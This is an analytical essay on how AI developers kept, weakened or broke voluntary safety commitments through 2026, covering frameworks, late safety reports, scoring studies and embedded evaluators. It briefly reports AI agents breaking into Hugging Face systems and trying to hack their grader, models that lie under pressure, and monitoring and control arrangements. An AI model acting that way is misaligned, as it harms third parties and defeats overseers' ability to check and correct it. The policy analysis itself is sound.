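OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, the risk that a model could manipulate people on a large scale, for instance during an election. Under its new criteria, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do in 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It decided that persuasion did not qualify and chose to rely on usage rules, such as a ban on political campaigning with its products, and on investigations of misuse. Oren Etzioni, a former chief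 executive of the Allen Institute for AI, told Goldman and Kahn that this was a mistake and wondered whether OpenAI was chasing revenue. A safety researcher from outside OpenAI found the decision reasonable, because persuasion is hard to test before release and vaguer than help with a weapon.

Competition does not explain this change well. Google DeepMind faced the same competition and added harmful manipulation to its framework five months later. OpenAI also lists harmful manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document it wrote in 2026 to meet legal requirements.

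Competition may have had more to do with OpenAI's lighter testing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (existing models given additional training). The new framework also relies more on automated tests, partly because, OpenAI said, it was releasing better models more often than ever. OpenAI did not mention rivals when it gave this reason, but a company under less pressure to release quickly would have had more time to test.

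Rivals do appear in a section on marginal risk, which contains the competitor clause. It applies if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements for that type of danger, on four conditions:

1. It has rigorously confirmed what the other developer did.
2. It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
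3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to back this up.

The fourth condition prevents the worst kind of spiral, because if two companies had this clause, neither could use it to drop its safeguards below the other's. But a single careless developer without such a clause could still weaken its safeguards, and everyone else could then lower theirs to just above that level. The second condition also becomes easier to meet as the situation gets worse, since an unguarded model adds less danger when criminals can already use another one.

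OpenAI can also take rivals into account without having to acknowledge it publicly. Its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior staff, advises on whether a model's safeguards are good enough, and the company's leaders may overrule it. The group must consider, among other things, "the baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the danger that other companies' models already pose. A rival's careless release could therefore influence an ordinary decision about safeguards.

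OpenAI has never announced that it has used the competitor clause. The clause requires an announcement, so OpenAI has either not used it or used it in breach of its conditions. Its silence is at best mild evidence of restraint, because it may never have faced a rival that met the description. The clause is still clear evidence for the race explanation, since OpenAI named its rivals' conduct as a reason to lower its safeguards. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, told Goldman and Kahn that competitive pressure, not safety, governs its decisions. But OpenAI, like Anthropic, was preparing for pressure that had not yet forced it to do anything.

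### Conditions on rivals at Google and Meta

By mid-2026 other companies had made their promises depend on rivals too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or cancelled pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached their danger thresholds, and that some cited conditions about competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cautioned that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and its reviewers share that concern. Their opinion of the changes may therefore be harsher than average, but anyone can verify the changes by comparing the old and new documents.

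OpenAI may lower a safeguard it has promised if a rival is careless. Anthropic makes no general promise to pause, and will delay only if it has a clear lead or its competitors are demonstrably careful. In its February 2025 version, Google DeepMind presented its security measures as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that whether Google adopted them might depend on what other developers did. That version had no equivalent of OpenAI's four conditions.

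Google's reasoning has some force. If several companies own equally capable models, a thief can steal from whichever company guards its model worst, so expensive security at one company does very little to protect the public. But as with Anthropic, a company that only wanted to save money would give the same reason.

Under Meta's first framework, from February 2025, a model reached the critical level only if it would uniquely enable someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. A model's rating could therefore fall because a rival had released something equally dangerous. OpenAI avoided this problem for biological weapons by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021, so rivals' new releases do not change the baseline.

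In April 2026 Meta replaced that framework. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes the new one as "significantly updated and more rigorous", and the Future of Life Institute credited it with more detail on identifying risks and with provisions on loss of control. A broader framework can still contain a weaker pledge to pause. Meta published it on the day it launched Muse Spark, the first model from its AI programme after what Fortune (2026) described as nine months spent completely rebuilding it. A company trying to catch up has an obvious motive to avoid promising to pause, but a company that has rebuilt its models also has good technical reasons to rewrite the rules for testing them. Meta did not present the change as a response to competitors.

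### Promises that companies missed

OpenAI's best-known missed promise is its July 2023 pledge to devote a fifth of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It gave the work to a new team called Superalignment, which it dissolved in May 2024 after the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team never received close to a fifth and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for chips.

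The race explanation fits this case well, because chips were scarce and any chip the team used could not be used for products. But OpenAI did not give this as the reason, and internal politics may also have mattered. In November 2023, Sutskever had voted to remove Sam Altman, the chief executive, who returned within days. The pledge was also hard to check, because OpenAI never explained how it would calculate the promised fifth.

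The Seoul commitments of May 2024, as AGORA records them, cover managing risks, accountability and openness to outsiders. Each company was to publish its safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The Midas Project (2025) checked the sixteen original signatories that month and concluded that AI companies had fallen short. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published frameworks by December 2025. Ten of them had signed at Seoul, so six of the original signatories were still missing from the list ten months after the deadline.

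One of the six, the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), had still published no framework by July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. The institute was also urging the French company Mistral to publish a full one. The lack of any penalty for ignoring the deadline is a likelier explanation for these cases than competition, because a framework takes little work to write, particularly for a company that is free to choose its own thresholds.

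xAI met the deadline only with a draft. On 10 February 2025 xAI (2025) published a document that applied only to future models "not currently in development", and promised an updated version within three months. Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported that 10 May had passed without one. The full framework that xAI eventually published is dated 20 August, more than three months late.

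In that framework, xAI made an unusually precise commitment not to release any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, which tests whether models contradict their beliefs when pressured to lie. About a week later, Gallagher writes, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 per cent of the time. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that loss of control is arguably a greater danger in models that act on their own, as coding agents do. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent, just under the limit.

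Complying here would have delayed a product, as the race explanation requires, but xAI did not mention rivals. The speed of the breach also suggests neglect, since a company that meant to apply the rule would have known the new model's score when it published the limit. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. However, xAI was on time with its next framework (xAI, 2025), which it wrote to comply with a California law and finished on 30 December 2025, two days before the law took effect.

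OpenAI may have missed a commitment in February 2026, depending on how one reads its framework. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity. The framework requires safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) before OpenAI uses such a model internally on a large scale. Gallagher reports that OpenAI acknowledged its measures might not appear to meet that standard, but called the wording ambiguous. OpenAI argued that the rule applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods, and admitted that it had no robust way to measure such autonomy.

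The framework gives little support to OpenAI's reading. It mentions long-range autonomy when describing the danger, but its list of required safeguards makes no exception for models that lack it. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already outscored every other model on tests of autonomous work, and argued that OpenAI should have settled any doubt before the release.

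This kind of failure is easy to miss when comparing old and new frameworks, because the company interprets the same text more loosely. If a company has promised to stop, competition for customers gives it a reason to find that it need not. According to Gallagher, Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, wrote that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the capabilities in question, though he did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result.

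### Safety reports that came late

Developers usually publish a safety report, often called a system card or model card, that describes how they tested a new model and what they found. Developers have released several important models before publishing their reports.

| Model | Released | Safety report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research (OpenAI) | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
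| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | None at release | – |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, updated (Google) | 12 February 2026 | With Gemini 3.1 Pro, a week later | 7 days |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 8 April 2026 | Dated 28 April 2026 | 20 days |

Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an "experimental" model and took the view that the report could be published later. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google did not cite competition as a reason, but waiting three weeks for the report would have meant holding back its strongest model while it was trying to overtake OpenAI.

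The updated Deep Think is a more doubtful case. It scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further tests before the launch. When Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week after the launch, Gallagher inferred that Deep Think had been running on the new model. If that is right, users had access to an unannounced frontier model for a week.

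Meta's launch announcement for Muse Spark mentioned a safety report, so the report dated 28 April may be a revised version of an earlier one.

xAI had not joined the White House pledges of 2023, but at Seoul it had promised to disclose its models' capabilities and inappropriate uses, as Fortune (2025) noted when Grok 4 came out with no report. It published the report on the same day as its overdue framework. The two documents were probably late for the same reason, which again looks more like neglect than a calculated response to rivals.

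GPT-4.1 differs from the others because OpenAI did not think it had to publish a report, saying the model was not a frontier model. In the same week, OpenAI promised in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release". OpenAI kept this promise as worded, since it already had more capable models, but OpenAI itself decided which models counted as frontier models. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, complained to Goldman and Kahn that companies had used technical definitions of the term as an excuse not to publish evaluations of powerful models.

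Competition explains a late report better than a missing one. A company in a hurry can release the model first and finish the report afterwards, and lose little by doing so. If it never publishes the report, it is avoiding only the work of writing it, or it has something it would prefer not to disclose.

### Promises that companies kept or strengthened

Most of the largest American developers published frameworks around the time of the Paris summit, including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which had none when they signed at Seoul. Google DeepMind had published its first framework four days before the Seoul summit began. It has since released three more versions, each adding something.

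Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) reported that version 2.0 of Google's framework, published the week before the Paris summit, addressed models that might deceive people to escape their control. Version 3.0, of September 2025, covered manipulation and expanded on misalignment. Version 3.1, of April 2026, introduced thresholds called Tracked Capability Levels alongside the existing critical ones and strengthened security against insiders and well-resourced criminals. An outside assessment, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the update an improvement overall but found its governance section thin. Google still relies mainly on its own judgement, and the Future of Life Institute could not tell which body inside the company could stop a release against the wishes of its executives.

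Meta improved its reporting within a few months. Its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) is dated 9 July, the day the model was released. The company disclosed that the model had reached Meta's high-risk threshold before safeguards, and that it released the model only after judging that safeguards reduced the remaining risk to moderate or lower. Microsoft issued a new version of its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) in February and warned readers to expect significant revisions as the science develops.

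Companies have also copied one another, as Amodei's race to the top predicts. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2025 framework that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's framework had partly inspired its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. Those criteria excluded persuasion, so companies can copy reasons for dropping safeguards as well as the safeguards themselves.

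None of these companies is known to have given up more to keep a promise than OpenAI did in August 2026. One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Separately, OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had Critical cyber capabilities.

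OpenAI slowed Astra's development and paused internal work on it that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI gave further details on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning, a late and important stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. New software inspected the models' internal activity at every step and alerted staff to suspicious behaviour. Staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The monitoring required compute equal to roughly 20 per cent of the inference compute it covered. OpenAI wrote that the security work had caused "great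 cost and delays" to its research.

It is less certain whether OpenAI followed its framework exactly. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, but some work on Astra continued under the stricter controls. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, also covered a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks, which OpenAI denied. Even so, the company acted when it only suspected that Astra was Critical, and it did not use its rivals as an excuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model was Critical, the first the company had placed at that level.

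This pause is evidence against the view that competition always defeats voluntary restraint. Part of the explanation is that much of the danger fell on OpenAI itself. A model that can break out of a test can also attack the company's own network, and another break-in would have harmed OpenAI's reputation and might have exposed it to lawsuits. In the two-developer game, this means the racer's own share of the harm was unusually large compared with its gain from speed. The pause was also short, and OpenAI could end it by completing engineering work it knew how to do, whereas Anthropic's abandoned promise could have required a pause with no foreseeable end.

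OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but Astra reached that level before the update. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. OpenAI was still working on a framework to make that its own rule.

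## Studies that score whether AI companies kept their promises

Supporters and critics of voluntary commitments can both find cases that support their view. A fairer test is to check every company that made a promise against the same list of requirements, and count both the promises kept and those broken.

### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The first version applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any others then available. The September version applied to any model more powerful than the signatory's own best. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect.

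*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what the indicator described. News reports, leaks and outside analyses did not count. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

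| Commitment | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Test models by attacking them, with internal and outside testers | 35 |
| Share information about dangers with companies and governments | 53 |
| Protect model weights from theft | 23 |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34 |
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92 |
| Report publicly on capabilities, limits and safety | 64 |
| Research risks to society | 55 |
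| Help address society's greatest challenges | 35 |

The average company scored 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, the last to sign, scored 13 per cent.

Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy to run the model. The paper gives an average score of 23 per cent in its results but 17 per cent in its abstract, and either figure is the lowest for any commitment. The figures differ because Palantir has full marks for weight security in the table of scores but is listed in the text among eleven companies that scored zero.

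This result fits the claim that companies neglect expensive safeguards, but it could also mean that some companies protect their weights well and keep their methods secret. Secrecy is a poor explanation for the 34 per cent score on rewards for reporting flaws, because rewards only work if outsiders know about them. Eight companies earned no points for these rewards, even though they cost little compared with training a frontier model. That looks more like neglect than a response to competition.

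The average score of 92 per cent for marking AI-generated content is misleadingly high, because companies that made no audio or image models received the points automatically. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84 per cent. Excluding this commitment would lower the overall average from 53 to 47 per cent. Every company also earned a point for describing its models' capabilities, which it would want to advertise anyway.

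The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, scored 74 per cent on average, compared with 41 per cent for the other ten companies. Membership may not explain the gap. The forum's members are all major model developers, while some of the other signatories develop few models, so promises about guarding model weights hardly apply to them.

### Scores for the Seoul commitments

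The simplest way to measure whether companies kept the Seoul commitments is to check whether they published a safety framework. The Midas Project applied a stricter test in February 2025 and found that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fulfilled every part of the promise. Four more companies had signed by November 2025. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the twenty had still published no framework, including all three Chinese signatories.

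*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the contents of twelve frameworks to distinguish detailed documents from empty ones, which a simple count of frameworks cannot do. Its 65 weighted criteria were adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and covered how each company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. The frameworks scored low, which the researchers thought might be natural in such a young field. They also found many commitments too vague for anyone to predict what a company would do or to determine afterwards whether it had kept its word, so trackers cannot count when these commitments are broken.

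### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute publishes its AI Safety Index twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and the companies' answers to a survey. The Future of Life Institute reported these grades:

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety framework, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
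| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

Of the eight companies in both editions, four received a lower grade, one a higher grade and three the same grade. OpenAI's decline may be trivial, because its score of 2.28 was only 0.02 short of a C+, but xAI and DeepSeek fell much further.

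Over the longer term, the leading companies' grades have improved. In the first edition, from 2024, Anthropic led with a C, Meta failed, and Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai received D+ or lower, according to coverage quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. Part of the improvement may come from disclosure, since a company that reveals more can earn a better grade without changing what it does. Cumming (2025) reported in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five companies had answered the institute's survey for the first time.

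The institute designed the Index to press companies through their reputations, partly to counter competitive pressure. If reputation is a strong motive, as believers in a race to the top hope, grades should rise from one edition to the next. Most did not rise in the latest edition, though companies had only half a year to respond.

The Index measures much more than promise-keeping. Nine of its indicators concern current harms and ten concern information sharing, and reviewers criticised Anthropic for its military work. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) pointed out that the scores also do not certify how safely individual models perform in use. Anthropic received the best grade for its safety framework less than five months after it removed the promise to pause from that framework. The reviewers' finding that four companies had weakened promises that put them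 at a disadvantage is better evidence of whether companies keep such promises than the grades are.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

Trackers and indexes rely mainly on what companies choose to disclose. In 2026, METR could compare a published safety report with the evidence behind it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff inside Anthropic for eleven weeks from 12 August. It held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic let it use AI models for free for the work.

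Anthropic's public Risk Report of August put the acceleration from AI below the policy threshold of a factor of two. Anthropic expressed doubts about this only in the private version, so nobody could have learned of them from the public one. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. As Brinsa recounts, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

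METR could not establish that the figure was above two. It relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate was 1.4. The public report's main fault was therefore overstated certainty, which is hard to detect without seeing a company's internal estimates.

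Anthropic's staff gave a much higher number. In informal polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The two figures are compatible, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explained. Cotra works at METR but was not involved in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Her reasoning has three steps:

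1. Training compute also drives progress and has not sped up, so doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast.
2. Better algorithms require both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute is fixed, output grows with the square root of labour, so labour must become 4 to 9 times as productive.
3. Ideas become harder to find, so sustaining the faster pace takes more still, perhaps a factor of 10.

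The calculation relies on rough assumptions at each step, but it shows that the way research is done can change a great deal even when the figure for overall progress sounds modest.

Using some private material, METR had already found problems in Anthropic's February report. It noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. It also warned that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it, a possibility that became the central issue by autumn. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, and it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

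METR had inside access but was not fully independent of Anthropic. Brinsa reports that the company could decline requests for information, and that Sam McCandlish, its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that its redactions made METR's work harder to check. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. This would have been the most direct of METR's planned measures of what the company devotes to safety at the expense of speed. Bot Mutiny adds that one member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that METR recognised it could lose access to companies if it criticised redactions.

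Anthropic had even more control over an earlier review of the same Risk Report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But if a company can veto reviews, readers cannot know whether it has suppressed harsher ones.

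### Would companies have done the same without a promise?

Scorers would still need to use judgement even if they had complete access. The two scorers in the White House study agreed on 76 per cent of their decisions. If each awarded points about 53 per cent of the time, they would have agreed on about half the decisions by chance, so they reached only about half of the further agreement that was possible. Wang and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to vague wording. Meta, for instance, earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

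Vague wording also makes scores depend more on the scorers' opinions. One of the Index's seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, runs the advocacy group Encode, and another reviewer might grade the same evidence differently. Wang and colleagues limited this problem by publishing a justification for every score, so anyone who disagrees can recalculate the results.

Scoring can also put companies that make ambitious promises at a disadvantage. Suppose one company makes two vague promises and keeps both, while another makes ten precise promises and keeps eight. The first scores 100 per cent and the second 80, even if the second has done far more for safety. Weighting promises by how much they cost to keep would help. The White House study gives describing a model's capabilities the same weight as running a programme to catch employees who might steal the model, but only the programme, which is more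 expensive, tests whether companies keep promises that go against their interests.

A more serious problem is that all sixteen companies in the study had signed the pledge. A company that had always tested its models earned the same points as one that started testing because of the pledge, so the average score of 53 per cent does not measure how much the pledge changed companies' behaviour. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did differently because of their commitments, though companies would have an obvious reason to exaggerate.

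Researchers could instead score the same practices before and after a pledge, both at companies that signed and at similar companies that did not. If the signatories' average rose from 40 to 60 per cent and the others' from 35 to 50, the estimated effect would be 20 minus 15, or 5 percentage points. This assumes that both groups would have improved equally without the pledge, which is doubtful because companies already planning to improve have the most reason to sign. The method would underestimate the effect if other companies copied the signatories, as Amodei expects in a race to the top.

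A study can avoid some of these difficulties by comparing measures a company promised with measures it did not. For example, the White House signatories promised to mark AI-generated audio and images but made no such promise about text. But text may be harder to mark, so a company might mark audio and images more often than text even without the promise.

A government negotiating new commitments could solve this by assigning promises at random. It could list 30 specific measures and ask each of sixteen companies to promise a randomly chosen 15. A year later, inspectors who did not know which measures each company had promised would check all 30. If companies had carried out 60 per cent of the 240 promised measures and 50 per cent of the 240 they had not promised, the difference would be just large enough to distinguish from chance, assuming that companies decided on each measure separately.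 The inspectors would need the kind of inside access that embedded evaluators have. They could return after a rival released a stronger model to see whether companies had abandoned the costly measures they had promised.

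## What happened when AI companies called for a slowdown in autumn 2026

In September 2026 the heads of several rival AI companies said publicly that AI development should slow down. No law required them to act on this, so what they did over the following weeks was a test of both sides of the argument about mandates. If good practice spreads through a race to the top, the other companies would be expected to copy the first to act, even at some sacrifice. They would be expected to agree only to measures that required little sacrifice if competition defeats voluntary restraint.

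### The calls for a slowdown

The calls followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who left with a grave warning about what AI could do to humanity. On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons for slowing down. Amodei wrote that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The other reason was the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

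Amodei saw little point in the slowdown that others proposed in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones of that time. Current models can deceive and cheat, which gives researchers something to study, and he believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a month's delay is worth more now than in 2023. Gan, by contrast, models safety knowledge as growing at a constant rate.

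His plan had three steps:

1. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, who check that it follows its safety practices, report incidents and examine its training processes as well as its finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

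Anthropic committed to the first step alone and asked governments to require it of other companies. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. He welcomed a federal framework for safety standards but added that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Elon Musk of xAI also said development needed to slow down.

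If these executives meant what they said, they were in something like an assurance game, as the remarks by Hassabis and Amodei at Davos had suggested. But an executive in a prisoner's dilemma would also like rivals to slow down, and could call for a general slowdown without intending to take part. Their statements are consistent with both games, so what the companies did next is better evidence of which one they were in.

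### What the White House Accord asks of its signatories

Seventeen days after the essay, President Trump signed the White House Accord with six executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Musk and Amodei. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the term that Trump ordered federal agencies to use for AI that same day. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. These are almost certainly the same document, because the date, signatories and terms all match.

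Each company that trains and deploys frontier models is to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and keep the model from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
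4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The Accord's controls also apply during training, which is an improvement on the White House commitments of 2023, which concentrated on testing models before release. However, the outside auditor judges only whether the controls operate "as intended", and the company decides what is intended. A company that chose to inspect only 1 per cent of its agents' actions could therefore pass the audit by doing so.

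The Accord contains no penalties, and Duball noted that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. It also does not limit the speed of development, which was the subject of Amodei's essay. The companies did agree to meet regularly to set safety standards, so the Accord covers part of his second step but not the part about pace.

The signatories wrote that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." Amodei and Zuckerberg each described the Accord as a start. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, instead wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu took to mean that Sacks considered the job done. Legislation did not look close. Trump still opposed it, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that technological change had made earlier congressional proposals obsolete and that consensus was hard to reach. Trump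 named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with people who misuse AI. As Duball pointed out, he did not name the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive claims by companies and would be an obvious choice to pursue a developer that broke a public promise.

Amodei's third step, reaching agreements with China, made less progress. He had ranked the possible agreements by difficulty. A ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported the president's refusal three days after the signing, although a summit with Xi Jinping had brought some progress. In his November essay, Amodei praised the White House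 for steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would help each government learn about accidents but would not slow AI development in either country.

### Evaluators with desks and badges

By the end of November, embedded evaluators had started work at Anthropic. Amodei wrote that the Accord advocated similar steps across the industry, but the Accord's requirement was weaker because its outside auditor could visit only once a year. An embedded evaluator stays, sees work in progress and might notice a secret project before it produces a model.

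The commitment may have sounded like a bigger change for Anthropic than it was. METR's staff had begun an eleven-week assessment inside the company on 12 August, a month before Amodei announced the policy. Lasting access goes further than one assessment, but Anthropic already knew roughly what hosting outside evaluators would be like. OpenAI's version began as a promise on social media. OpenAI will have copied Anthropic once it gives evaluators comparable access. If it does so without being forced by a law or a new accident, that will be a good example of Amodei's theory.

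Karpf doubts that such evaluators can do much without government behind them. Amodei had cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent, and Karpf replied that they are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so an evaluator with the same skills and a fifth of the salary would eventually apply for one. If Anthropic's funders matched that salary, the evaluators would depend on the people they were supposed to check. Karpf compared the arrangement to the one between the energy company Enron, which collapsed in an accounting scandal, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen. He also quoted the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

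The Enron comparison goes too far in METR's case, since METR accepted no payment for its work at Anthropic. METR also published an estimate in November that made Anthropic's August report look too reassuring, which a captured auditor would have avoided. Karpf's point about salaries is harder to answer, since Anthropic had already offered a job to a member of METR's team, who declined it. Gyges is right that Anthropic could end the arrangement, because it is voluntary. The evaluators can therefore make it harder for Anthropic to hide what it is doing, but they cannot make Anthropic stop.

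### A two-week wait and a six-week delay

On 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced two measures that directly affect the speed of development. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes both. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable. It had also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei said that Anthropic wanted the time mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the decision.

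The 14-day wait is meant to slow the loop in which each model speeds up work on the next. It delays research by less than 14 days per model, because researchers can keep using the previous one. If a new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the old one did, 14 days of work with the old model would take 9.3 days with the new one, so researchers lose 4.7 days. Three such models would delay them by two weeks in total.

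Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project has estimated the effects with a detailed model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gave these median delays, including those for the longer wait that Amodei wants the law to require of every developer:

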